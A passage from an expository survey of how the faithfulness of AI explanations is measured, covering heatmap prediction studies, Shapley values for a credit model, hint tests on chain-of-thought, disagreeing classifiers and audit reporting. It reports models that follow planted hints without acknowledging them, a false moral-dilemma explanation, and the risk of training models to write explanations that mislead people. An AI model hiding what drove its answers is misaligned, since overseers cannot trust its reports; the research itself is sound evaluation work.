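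Individual scores varied widely around the averages. Among people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 got at least 80% of the answers right, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Lower correctness therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score by a similar amount.

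After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and succeeded at the test, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 found no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. Others may have held a false belief that happened to give the right answers. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath, so they may not have understood what the heatmap was for.

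Participants' sense of understanding fell more slowly than their accuracy as heatmap correctness decreased. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although the group's accuracy was barely above chance. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when heatmaps were fully correct, but in most other cases hardly at all.

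### What a prediction score reveals about fidelity

Baer and colleagues knew how correct each heatmap was and measured the effect on prediction. An evaluator usually wants to infer an unknown level of fidelity from people's predictions, which is harder. In the experiment, someone who scored near chance could have come from any of the four groups, so a low score was weak evidence of an incorrect heatmap.

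A faithful explanation can lead to wrong predictions in several ways. The reader may misunderstand it, as many people misunderstood the percentages in the cancer-risk tool. The explanation may also be true but cover too little. Hase and Bansal describe a case where Anchor explained a positive classification of a film review by the single word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the model's answer after an edit that changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and replaced other words too. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it provided no basis for a prediction, and a wrong prediction would not show that the rule was false.

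Colin and colleagues accept a version of this point. They designed their measure to combine an explanation's accuracy with its intelligibility, so an explanation gets a low score if it is accurate but incomprehensible or clear but inaccurate. An evaluator who sees only the low score can't tell which problem caused it.

A high score is more informative if the experiment rules out other ways to succeed. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, anyone who scored above 75% must have had a heatmap that was at least 85% correct. The researchers could ensure this because they invented the data, the classes and the AI's rule. With a real model, people may bring useful knowledge to the task, and an evaluator rarely knows how much. Even in the artificial task, a high score didn't distinguish heatmaps that were 85% correct from fully correct ones, because some people did well with each.

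Even with better experimental controls, success in a prediction test can provide evidence of behavioural fidelity at most, because the test compares a reader's answers only with the model's outputs. A reader who used the additive surrogate to predict the credit model's decisions would get every one right, even if she wrongly concluded that the lender adds up points.

### Usefulness and fidelity

One might object to this separation because explanations are meant for people to use, and one that no reader can use has failed at its purpose, however well it scores on a metric of accuracy. Colin and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should judge explanation methods by whether they help people understand a model, and that scores computed without people can't establish this.

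An explanation's usefulness depends on the reader. A printout of a network's weights doesn't help most loan applicants. If the lender gave it to an engineer who could work with it, it would become useful without becoming more accurate.

The two failures need different repairs. If people predict badly because the explanation is false, the lender needs a different explanation method, but if they misread a true explanation, the lender needs a better display, a clearer statement of the claim or a different choice of what to include. Sokol and Vogt therefore recommend testing the parts of an explanation system separately, with mainly computational checks on the algorithm that produces the content and user studies of how people receive the explanation.

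## Explanations in words, judged by language models

A written explanation needs more interpretation than a chart of numbers. Suppose the denied applicant receives a letter that says "We refused your application because of a missed payment and high balances." This is false if it means that the refusal required both balances to be high, because one would have been enough, but true if it means a missed payment and at least one high balance. A formula fixes the meaning of a Shapley value, even if few applicants know the formula, whereas someone has to interpret the letter's sentence before anyone can compare it with the model. Researchers now often use a language model to do this.

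### Attributions rewritten as prose

Language models can write explanations as well as judge them. Given the applicant's three Shapley values, a language model might produce either of these sentences:

- "Your missed payment counted most against you, and your two balances counted equally."
- "Your missed payment counted most against you, and paying off either balance would have improved your score."

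The first sentence keeps the order and the tie but drops the sizes. The second adds a false claim, which the numbers don't support, that paying off one balance would help. An evaluator could ask another language model to reconstruct the ranking from each sentence and compare it with the original values. Both sentences could pass, since both put the missed payment first and neither ranks one balance above the other. The check would catch some mistakes in the rewriting, but it wouldn't show that the prose is true of the credit model.

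Rago and colleagues found no manageable way to put SHAP values into words in their cancer-risk study. A language model will produce a fluent sentence anyway, and a sentence that wrongly describes a SHAP value as the effect of a single change is shorter and easier to follow than a correct one.

### Text written before and after an answer

Language models can also explain their own answers. If a user asks a model why it gave an answer, its reply is a post-hoc self-explanation. Chain-of-thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, is not strictly post-hoc. The model generates each word partly from the words before it, so the answer may depend on the reasoning text. But the text can still omit something that influenced the answer or include a step that made no difference. For both kinds of text, evaluators must therefore work out how to compare sentences with the model's computation.

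### The hint test

One common way to do this is to plant an influence on the answer and see whether the text mentions it.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor suggested B.
3. Keep the case if the answer switches to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the text acknowledges the hint as a factor in the answer.

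If a model switches its answer when a hint is added to the question, that is evidence that the hint had an effect, and the experimenter can observe the switch without looking inside the network. This evidence isn't always conclusive, because a model that is unsure of its answer may switch after any change in the question's wording. If the hint had no effect, an explanation that doesn't mention it hasn't omitted anything that influenced the answer.

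Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. All 12 write a chain of thought before answering. Each model answered 498 exam-style questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these runs, the model switched its answer to the hinted one.

The result depends on which part of the output an evaluator reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their answers. The gap may also arise because a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it and so leaves out most of it.

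### Three classifiers, the same texts

A person or a program has to carry out step 4 for thousands of texts. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave all 10,276 cases to three automatic classifiers. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, a pipeline, ran the same search and then had three language models classify the unmatched texts by majority vote. The third used a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

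The word search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of the texts, the pipeline in 82.6% and the Sonnet judge in 69.7%. The gap between the pipeline and the judge varied greatly with the type of hint.

| Type of hint | Cases | Pipeline (%) | Sonnet judge (%) | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery-related: someone suggested the answer | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 |
| Consistency: the model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 |
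| Metadata: the question's data contain the answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 |
| Unethical: the information was improperly obtained | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 |
| Grader: the answer comes from the marking system | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 |

These five types account for all 10,276 cases, and the breakdown has no row for the sixth, a visual pattern.

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

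κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On flattery-related hints, the two classifiers agreed in 56.5% of cases. But the pipeline accepted nearly every text and the Sonnet judge accepted about half, so they would have agreed in 53.7% of cases even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

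The word search's figure of 74.4% may be wrong. It matches the average of the results for individual models, but the results for individual types of hint average about 82%, so one set must contain an error. If 82% is right, the panel of three language models added almost nothing to the word search. The totals for the pipeline and the Sonnet judge are the same either way, so the comparison between them is unaffected.

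The choice of classifier also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under the Sonnet judge, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. A model's rank may depend partly on which hints it followed, since the score of a model that often followed flattery-related hints would fall further under the Sonnet judge than that of a model that mostly followed grader hints.

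Published figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ even more. Chen and colleagues reported an acknowledgement rate of 39%, while Young later obtained 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with the Sonnet judge. The classifiers may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different prompts and different versions of the model.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

A typical disputed text reads roughly, "The professor suggested B, and after a careful analysis of the chemistry, I arrive at B as well." The word search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. The Sonnet judge does not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason and the professor as incidental. Young calls the two standards mention and dependence, considers both defensible, and attributes the gap to the difference between them, not to measurement error.

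In the terms Shanklin and colleagues use for numerical metrics, these would be rival specifications. The flattery-related cases fit that description well. The pipeline accepted 883 texts that the Sonnet judge rejected, while the judge accepted only two that the pipeline rejected, as one would expect if the judge applied a stricter version of the same test.

The distinction between mention and dependence explains the results for the other hints less well. A text can hardly give a hint as a reason without referring to it, so any text that passes the dependence standard should also pass the mention standard. Yet across all five hint types, the Sonnet judge accepted 722 texts that the pipeline rejected, 297 of them with metadata hints. In one example, a model wrote that answer D seemed most consistent with "the expected format". The phrase matched no keyword, but the Sonnet judge took it as an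 indirect reference to the metadata. Either the pipeline missed a reference or the judge saw one that wasn't there. Choosing more clearly between mention and dependence would not settle this disagreement, because it comes from measurement error, or at least from a dispute about a vague phrase.

Dependence may also be a better standard than mention for measuring fidelity. The disputed chemistry text comes from a case where the answer changed to B only after the hint appeared. If the hint caused the change, the text is misleading about why the model chose B, and a classifier that accepts it as an acknowledgement is accepting an inaccurate account. An equivalent letter to the loan applicant would read, "We noted your missed payment. After a full review of your balances, we have refused your application." The letter mentions the missed payment, which was the decisive factor, but implies that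 the balances alone led to the refusal. Dependence is the better standard for judging whether that letter is accurate. Mention may be enough for a supervisor who only wants to know whether a suspicious hint was present and will investigate further.

The Sonnet judge's standard is better, but it may not be the better classifier, because it could often misjudge dependence. Young had no human labels to compare the verdicts with, so he couldn't establish how often each classifier was wrong by its own standard. He recommends applying at least two classifiers and reporting the range of results. A range is more informative than a single figure, but the correct rate could still lie outside it if all the classifiers share a mistake.

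### Two metrics for written explanations

Written explanations can also be tested without hints. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two automatic faithfulness metrics to self-explanations from four language models. The metrics gave opposite results on 48.3% of the explanations for ECQA, a set of 310 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Across six sets of questions, the figure was 50.4%.

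The first metric averages three scores:

- The model writes questions based on its explanation. The score is the share that the explanation can answer.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. The score is 1 if the model then changes its answer and 0 if it does not.
- The model names five important words, and the evaluator blanks them out. If the model still answers confidently with all five missing, it scores 0. Otherwise the score is how often it reports too little information when one word at a time is missing.

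The second metric resembles the middle score. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to support a particular alternative answer. Then, in a new session, it is given the edited text and answers the original question again. The explanation passes if the model's answer changes to that alternative.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Dhaini and colleagues converted the first metric, an average between 0 and 1, into a pass or fail. They passed explanations at or above the 75th percentile for the dataset. That should pass about a quarter, but on ECQA at least a third passed, probably because many explanations tied at the cutoff. On average, 104 of the 310 explanations passed only the first metric and 46 passed only the second. The first metric therefore passed 58 more explanations than the second, so these cutoffs made disagreement on at least 19% of explanations unavoidable.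 The remaining 29 percentage points of disagreement arose because the two metrics passed different explanations.

Both metrics mostly test whether a model follows text placed in its prompt. A model that follows any text it is given would do well on the rewriting tests, even if its original explanation was invented. An accurate explanation would not prevent a model from failing if it could answer correctly without the altered text and ignored it. The same model also writes the explanation, edits it and responds to the edited version, so a low score may reflect clumsy editing.

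Dhaini and colleagues used each metric to select explanations as examples for the models to imitate on school mathematics problems. Compared with random selection, examples selected with the first metric lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, and those selected with the second lowered it by 40.5.

### Descriptions of a network's internal units

Researchers also use language models to describe single units inside a network. One language model is given inputs that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second language model, the simulator, is given only the description and a set of inputs, and predicts how active the unit will be for each input. The score is usually the correlation between these predictions and the unit's actual activations. This is a form of forward simulation in which the reader, here the simulator, predicts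 a value inside the network instead of the final output.

The third unit of the four-unit credit network computes R(2*a* + *b* + *c* − 2). Suppose its description is "responds to a missed payment and high balances". The table compares three simulators that make different predictions from this description. The first predicts that the unit counts high balances only when there is a missed payment. The second predicts that the unit is fully on when there is a missed payment and at least one high balance, and fully off otherwise. The third predicts that each of the three features adds 1.

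| *a*, *b*, *c* | Unit's real value | Counts balances | On or off | Adds all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The same description scores anywhere from 0.82 to 1.00. The score also depends on the test inputs. If the evaluator used only the three inputs that activate the unit, the simulator that adds all the features would score 1.00, because its predictions would all be 1 too high and a constant error doesn't affect correlation. The on-or-off simulator would have no score, because its predictions would never vary.

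Even an explanation with a perfect score describes only when the unit is active, not what it does to the output. In this network, the unit adds 4 points to the output for each unit of activity. An engineer who wants to understand the mechanism needs both facts.

### Whether self-explanations help to predict a model

Results also depend on the simulator when language models explain their own behaviour, and several studies from 2026 show how large this effect can be. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because hints change fewer answers, leaving fewer cases to examine. They instead tested whether a model's self-explanation helps another language model predict what the first will do.

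They asked 18 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes/no questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, so that they would be realistic. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

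normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, so the normalised gain is 10.2 / 28.8, or about 36%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Some answers vary from run to run and no explanation could make them fully predictable, so Mayne and colleagues estimate that the highest possible gain for Qwen 3 32B is about 78%.

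The method exposed some clearly false explanations. In a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer.

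The results are less clear about how much a model's explanations reveal about that model in particular. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain, which had been between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this difference, which was consistent across all five model families, as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Most of the gain, however, remained when another model wrote the explanation. Those other models also hadn't seen the first model's other answers, so the experiment doesn't establish that an outside observer who had studied them would do worse than the model itself.

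The gain also depended on the predictor.

| Predictor | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 |

The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points and the others 11 or 12. Normalising was meant to account for the stronger predictors having less room to improve, but their normalised gains are still about a third lower. These two predictors also handled fewer cases. However, the five predictors mostly agreed on which models gave the more helpful explanations, so the scores are more reliable for ranking models than as absolute measures.

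Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar pattern with yes/no questions about general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Post-hoc explanations and chains of thought helped about equally. But when 28 people did the task with explanations from GPT-4, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

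These figures for people and language models are not quite comparable, because the people had to guess every time, while the language models could apparently decline. On one type of question, the weaker language model was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation. That is worse than chance, which suggests that Hong and Roth counted declining to guess as an error. Some of the model's improvement may therefore have come from answering more often.

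A third study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found that whether explanations appear to help can depend on the simulator. It compared explanations from two models before and after the models were trained to explain their behaviour. The original explanations gave no benefit with any of the five simulators, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations produced after training helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones. They contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these claims were often wrong. The weak simulators' own predictions may have been so poor that even unreliable claims improved them, while the strong simulators' predictions were good enough for the same claims to make them worse. The paper suggests that its results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different.

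### Replacing people with language models

Language models make these tests much cheaper. The Sonnet judge classified 10,276 texts for $48.99, or about half a cent each. Mayne and colleagues collected predictions for about 400,000 pairs of cases, far more than any experiment with people described so far. Evaluators can also repeat a test with the same prompt and settings while the same version of the model is available. A language model that starts each case in a new session isn't affected by fatigue or by earlier cases, unlike the people whose ratings of coloured words drifted during the study.

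However, the score still depends on a reader, and a language model is not a good substitute for every human reader. In Hong and Roth's study, the language model's predictions matched people's predictions on the same questions only about 60% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. An explanation that helps the language model may therefore do little to help the people it is meant for. A language model may also favour explanations from models in its own family. Mayne and colleagues noticed that Gemma 3 27B, when used as the predictor, seemed to rate the Gemma family's explanations relatively well, although they saw no such preference in the OpenAI models.

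The choice of reader matters even more if developers train models on these scores. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a language model this way, rewarding it for explanations that help an external simulator or judge predict its behaviour. The aim is to get definite claims, such as that the model refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". Such a claim would be useful to an auditor even though the policy it describes is a poor one. But because the reward depends on what the simulator can do with the text, a model could learn to raise its score with wording that the simulator decodes correctly and a person misreads, much like the highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg called Trojan explanations.

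## Study designs that separate fidelity, display and reader

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two explanation methods better helps people predict a model's decisions. Method A has higher fidelity and its software draws heatmaps, while method B has lower fidelity and its software draws bar charts. In this invented example, people who study A's heatmaps then predict 60% of the decisions correctly, and people who study B's bar charts predict 68%. The researcher might conclude that B explains the model better, or that fidelity makes no difference to readers.

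But the comparison changed the method and the display at the same time. A crossed design pairs each method with each display, which here requires two more groups of readers.

| | Heatmap | Bar chart | Gain from the bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (higher fidelity) | 60% | 74% | 14 points |
| Method B (lower fidelity) | 55% | 68% | 13 points |
| Gain from method A | 5 points | 6 points | |

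Method A now scores 5 or 6 points higher than method B in both displays, and the bar chart scores 13 or 14 points higher than the heatmap for both methods. Going from A's heatmap to B's bar chart loses 5 points because the method is weaker and gains 13 because the display is clearer, which produces the 8-point lead that misled the researcher.

### Using a crossed design

Crossing methods with displays separates their effects, but methods differ in more than fidelity. Method A's explanations might also name fewer features, which could make them easier to remember. To credit the 5 or 6 points to fidelity alone, the researcher would have to vary fidelity directly, as Baer and colleagues did by moving a heatmap sideways. Some combinations of method and display may also be unavailable. Rago and colleagues, for example, had no text version of SHAP for their cancer-risk study.

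A crossed design needs many readers. Suppose each of the four groups has 50 people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, the figure Baer and colleagues assumed when planning their experiment. Method A's average advantage of 5.5 points would then have a 95% margin of error of 4.8. Researchers may also want to know whether the effect of the method depends on the display, which is called an interaction. In the table, the interaction is only 1 point (6 minus 5), but its margin of error would be 9.6, so researchers could miss a large interaction. Halving either margin would take four times as many people.

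Most published studies vary little besides the explanation method. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews experiments in which people saw heatmaps over images. Researchers varied the explanation method in 79.4% of these experiments, but the quality of the heatmaps in only 10.3%. The review's list of common factors does not include the display.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to seven kinds of chart and heatmap. Perceived understanding rose with all seven, by 0.19 to 0.53. The largest gain came from the only scenario with an image and the smallest from the only one with text, so the difference could be due to the visualisation, the type of data or the task. The paper acknowledges that separating method from task would require testing several methods in the same scenario.

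Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, changed the model and the display separately. In a series of studies, 818 people saw visual explanations of loan decisions. Making the model less biased raised people's trust in it by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the display so that people noticed less of the bias also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, although the model was just as biased as before and comprehension hardly changed. An auditor who measured only trust could not tell whether a lender had made its model less biased or made the bias harder to notice.

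### Controls and their costs

Other controls deal with the remaining influences on a reader's score, and most of them make the study less like real use.

| Control | What it rules out | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a known correct explanation | Errors in estimating fidelity | The model is simpler than most deployed ones, or only simulated |
| Equal information in every display | One display winning because it contains more | Designers normally choose content to suit the display |
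| Random or placebo explanations | Gains from other cues, or from merely having an explanation | No honest lender would send one |
| A group with no explanation | Success through guessing or prior knowledge | Where the law requires reasons, no applicant is in this position |
| An unfamiliar task | Help or harm from prior beliefs | Real readers have such beliefs |
| A question about what the explanation says | Mistaking a misread explanation for a false one | The question may make people read more closely than usual |
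| Several judges or metrics | Results that depend on a single judge or metric | Little, though all of them may share a fault |

A ground-truth explanation requires knowledge of the model itself, such as we have for the credit formula, and not just the right answer about the data. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration tested heatmaps for a system that detects breast lesions. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion in a known place. Heatmaps made with the Ablation CAM method overlapped the lesions much better than those made with Eigen CAM. The researchers are right to count this as plausibility rather than fidelity, because the detector might have relied on something elsewhere in the image, and a faithful heatmap would then miss the lesion.

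An experimenter can check that two displays contain equal information by asking whether a careful person could recover the same numbers from both. Kaufman and colleagues found that people understood a model better when the display gave explicit attribution values. Part of that benefit may come from the added information rather than the design, since unlabeled bars show the values only roughly. Kölmel and colleagues gave all their groups the same access to counterfactuals to avoid this problem.

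Random explanations can reveal cues that the experimenter overlooked. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. The explanations were all bar charts in the same style, but their values came from SHAP, one of two kinds of linear model or a random number generator.

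| Source of the bars | Correct with 19 features (%) | Correct with 27 features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression (linear) | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Random bars contain no information about the models, so the expected result is 50%, but with 27 features the result was 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the prediction errors also shown on the screen, although they had been told not to rely on them. Always choosing the model with the lower error would have been right in five of ten comparisons with 19 features and six of ten with 27, close to the results for random bars. With 27 features, SHAP's 69.5% is 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than random bars.

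Ridge regression did worse than random bars with 27 features, perhaps because its bars distracted people from the displayed error. A group with no bars would have helped test this. Baer and colleagues also lacked a group without explanations, so they cannot tell whether their least accurate heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebic ones and with no explanation. Its participants chose an age at which to claim US Social Security benefits, and the researchers measured satisfaction and performance separately.

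When explanations have no effect, a comprehension question can help researchers find out why. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to estimate ages from photographs with a model's help. The model's predictions made people more accurate, but adding a heatmap made no significant difference to accuracy or trust, whether the heatmap came from an accurate model, an inaccurate one or a random process. People may have ignored the heatmaps, misread them, or read them correctly and learned nothing useful about anyone's age.

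The wording of a comprehension question affects what it measures. Kaufman and colleagues asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power and which factors pushed the decision towards "yes" or "no". Someone who wrongly believes that clearing the denied applicant's card balance would take 2.17 points off her score could answer all three correctly. Detecting that mistake requires a question about what the number means. The question also has to be about the explanation, not the model. Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, so a participant who accurately described what a misplaced heatmap highlighted could still count as wrong.

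Unfamiliar tasks similarly hide the effect of readers' prior beliefs. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), an experiment on ways to display a model's rules, took real diabetes data, renamed features such as age and body mass index after minerals, and invented a disease. Participants could not use their medical knowledge, but a study designed this way also could not reveal that applicants expect any debt repayment to help. Running the study with both real and invented names would show how much prior beliefs change the result.

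Reporting several measures together can show whether they agree. Yeh and colleagues gave 16 people explanations of models that received both an image and a caption, and asked which of the two the model relied on. They reported people's accuracy beside each method's infidelity score and concluded that more faithful explanations communicated the important feature better. They compared only four methods, so this is weak evidence of a general relationship.

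### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system one at a time before testing them together. The parts are the content that an algorithm extracts from the model, the display that presents it, and the delivery, which is the process of communicating it to a person. They compare this approach to software engineering, where programmers test single components (unit tests), groups of components (integration tests), the whole program (system tests) and finally whether the program meets its users' needs (acceptance tests).

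The lender could do the same. It would first check the Shapley values against the formula, which requires no readers. It would then test whether people can read values off the bar chart. The chart could show any numbers for this test. If applicants can phone with questions, the lender would also check whether the staff answer them correctly. It would test the whole process with applicants only after these checks.

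Measuring fidelity, display and reader separately makes it easier to locate failures that a single overall rating might miss. For example, Sokol and Vogt call an explanation dangerous if it is effective but incorrect, and a wasted effort if it is correct but ineffective.

They also expect the approach to reduce the need for user studies. In their view, a new algorithm for producing counterfactuals needs only computational checks, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that user study results often do not carry over to other settings. For example, evidence that people understand a counterfactual about a loan is not strong evidence that patients will understand one about a tumour.

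### When the display changes the claim

Sokol and Vogt describe the presentation of information as "virtually independent" of how an algorithm extracts it and whether it is valid. In their example, a digital clock is better for reading the exact time and an analogue clock for following intervals, but both show the same time. The example works because each clock has one accepted reading, so a slow clock is wrong in either form.

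Shapley values have no single accepted interpretation, but the display can supply one. If the lender labels the applicant's bars "average contribution over all orders", the label is true. A waterfall plot of the same values may suggest that a missed payment alone scores 2.67, which is false. An interactive page might take 2.17 points off her score when she moves a slider to clear her card balance, which would also be false. Since the numbers are the same in all three displays, it seems that they have no fidelity until someone displays them, in which case the lender cannot test the content first and the display afterwards.

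Some researchers design their evaluations to include the reader. Mayne and colleagues expect a faithful explanation to make the model's answers in similar cases easier to predict. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) argues that checking explanations against a ground-truth dataset is unsuitable for its setting, because an explanation's success depends on the user and the context as well as the model and the explanation.

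The lender can answer much of this objection by stating in advance whether 2.17 is the card balance's average contribution or the effect of clearing it. A computer can then confirm the first claim or refute the second without a reader. The lender needs readers only to test whether a particular display leads people to the stated claim. The healthcare review is right that success depends on the user, but a stated claim is true or false regardless of who reads it. Sokol and Vogt's separation therefore holds if the lender tests the numbers together with a claim.

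This is only a partial answer, because the lender could state an easily satisfied claim that nobody would take from the display. The statement about averages is true whenever the calculation is correct. But if 60 of 100 applicants come away believing that clearing the card would take off 2.17 points, they will act on that false belief. An evaluator should therefore also test the claims readers take from the display. Conversations are harder to evaluate, because an assistant that answers follow-up questions makes new claims each time, and an evaluator can check only a sample.

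The display can also change the measured effect of fidelity, even when the claim stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who don't understand a display guess and get 50% right, while people who understand it get 80% right with method A and 65% with method B. If a third of people understand the heatmap, the average scores are 60% for A and 55% for B, as in the opening example. If four-fifths understand the bar chart, the averages are 74% and 62%. A's advantage is 5 points with the heatmap and 12 with the bar chart, so a study that used only the heatmap would understate the value of fidelity.

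Some evidence suggests that interactions between an explanation and its display can be small. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated explanations presented as text alone or as text with a plot. Adding a plot raised the average rating on all eight scales, but explanations that did well as text also tended to do well with the plot, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 for the four methods available in both formats. However, both formats included text, which may have established the explanation's claim regardless of the plot, and language models' ratings don't measure what people understand.

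### What an auditor could report

An auditor could report an explanation's claim, its fidelity score under that claim, how it was displayed, and how many readers understood the claim. Reporting the most common misreading would also help. Suppose the lender tests two notices for the denied applicant, each with 100 people. The reader counts in the table are invented, but the fidelity results follow from the credit model.

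| | Chart | Written notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each bar is a feature's average contribution over all orders | Removing the missed payment alone would bring approval, and clearing one balance alone would not |
| Fidelity under the claim | Correct for all three features | Correct for all three features |
| Display | Bar chart with a one-line note | Two sentences |
| Readers who understood the claim | 25 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
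| Most common misreading | Clearing a debt lowers the score by the length of its bar (60 readers) | The balances do not matter (12 readers) |
| Fidelity under the misreading | Wrong for both balances | Wrong, since clearing both would bring the score to 0 |

The auditor should report both the fidelity score and how well readers predicted the lender's decisions. The fidelity score alone would make the two notices look equally good. If she reported only the readers' accuracy, the lender might replace its calculation when the problem was in the chart. She should also say who the readers were and how many would have picked the right meaning by guessing.

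Recent proposals cover parts of such a report. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the exact specification of a fidelity test and the reasons for choosing it, which covers the claim and the score. They also mention that the research organisation FinRegLab has used other criteria to test tools that generate reasons for credit denials.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for anyone who introduces a new metric. Its fields include the property the metric is meant to measure, its assumptions, its known failures, ways to raise the score without improving the explanation, and what to do when metrics disagree. In an example card for the deletion test, they describe the test as measuring whether the highlighted features are necessary for the model to stay confident, which is close to stating a claim. They recommend prioritizing deletion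 over insertion when an auditor needs to find the features necessary to the model.

The example also shows that the form lacks a field for whether high or low values are good. According to the card, redundant features can make the deletion score "artificially low despite a good explanation". In the usual version of the test, however, a low area under the curve is good, and redundancy raises it, as with the credit model's two balances. Someone comparing the card with published results could therefore correct for the problem in the wrong direction. Because the card describes metrics, it also has no field for how a particular explanation was displayed or what its readers understood.

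Lago and colleagues propose a card for explanations in medical devices, which comes closer to what an auditor needs. The card lists the intended audience, the task, the model and the setting where the developers validated the explanation. It reports consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness separately, so agreement with radiologists alone does not qualify a heatmap as faithful. None of the four criteria covers whether radiologists understand what the heatmap is meant to show. In the mammogram example, they evaluated the first three criteria but not usefulness, which they define as the explanation's effect on people's performance on the task.
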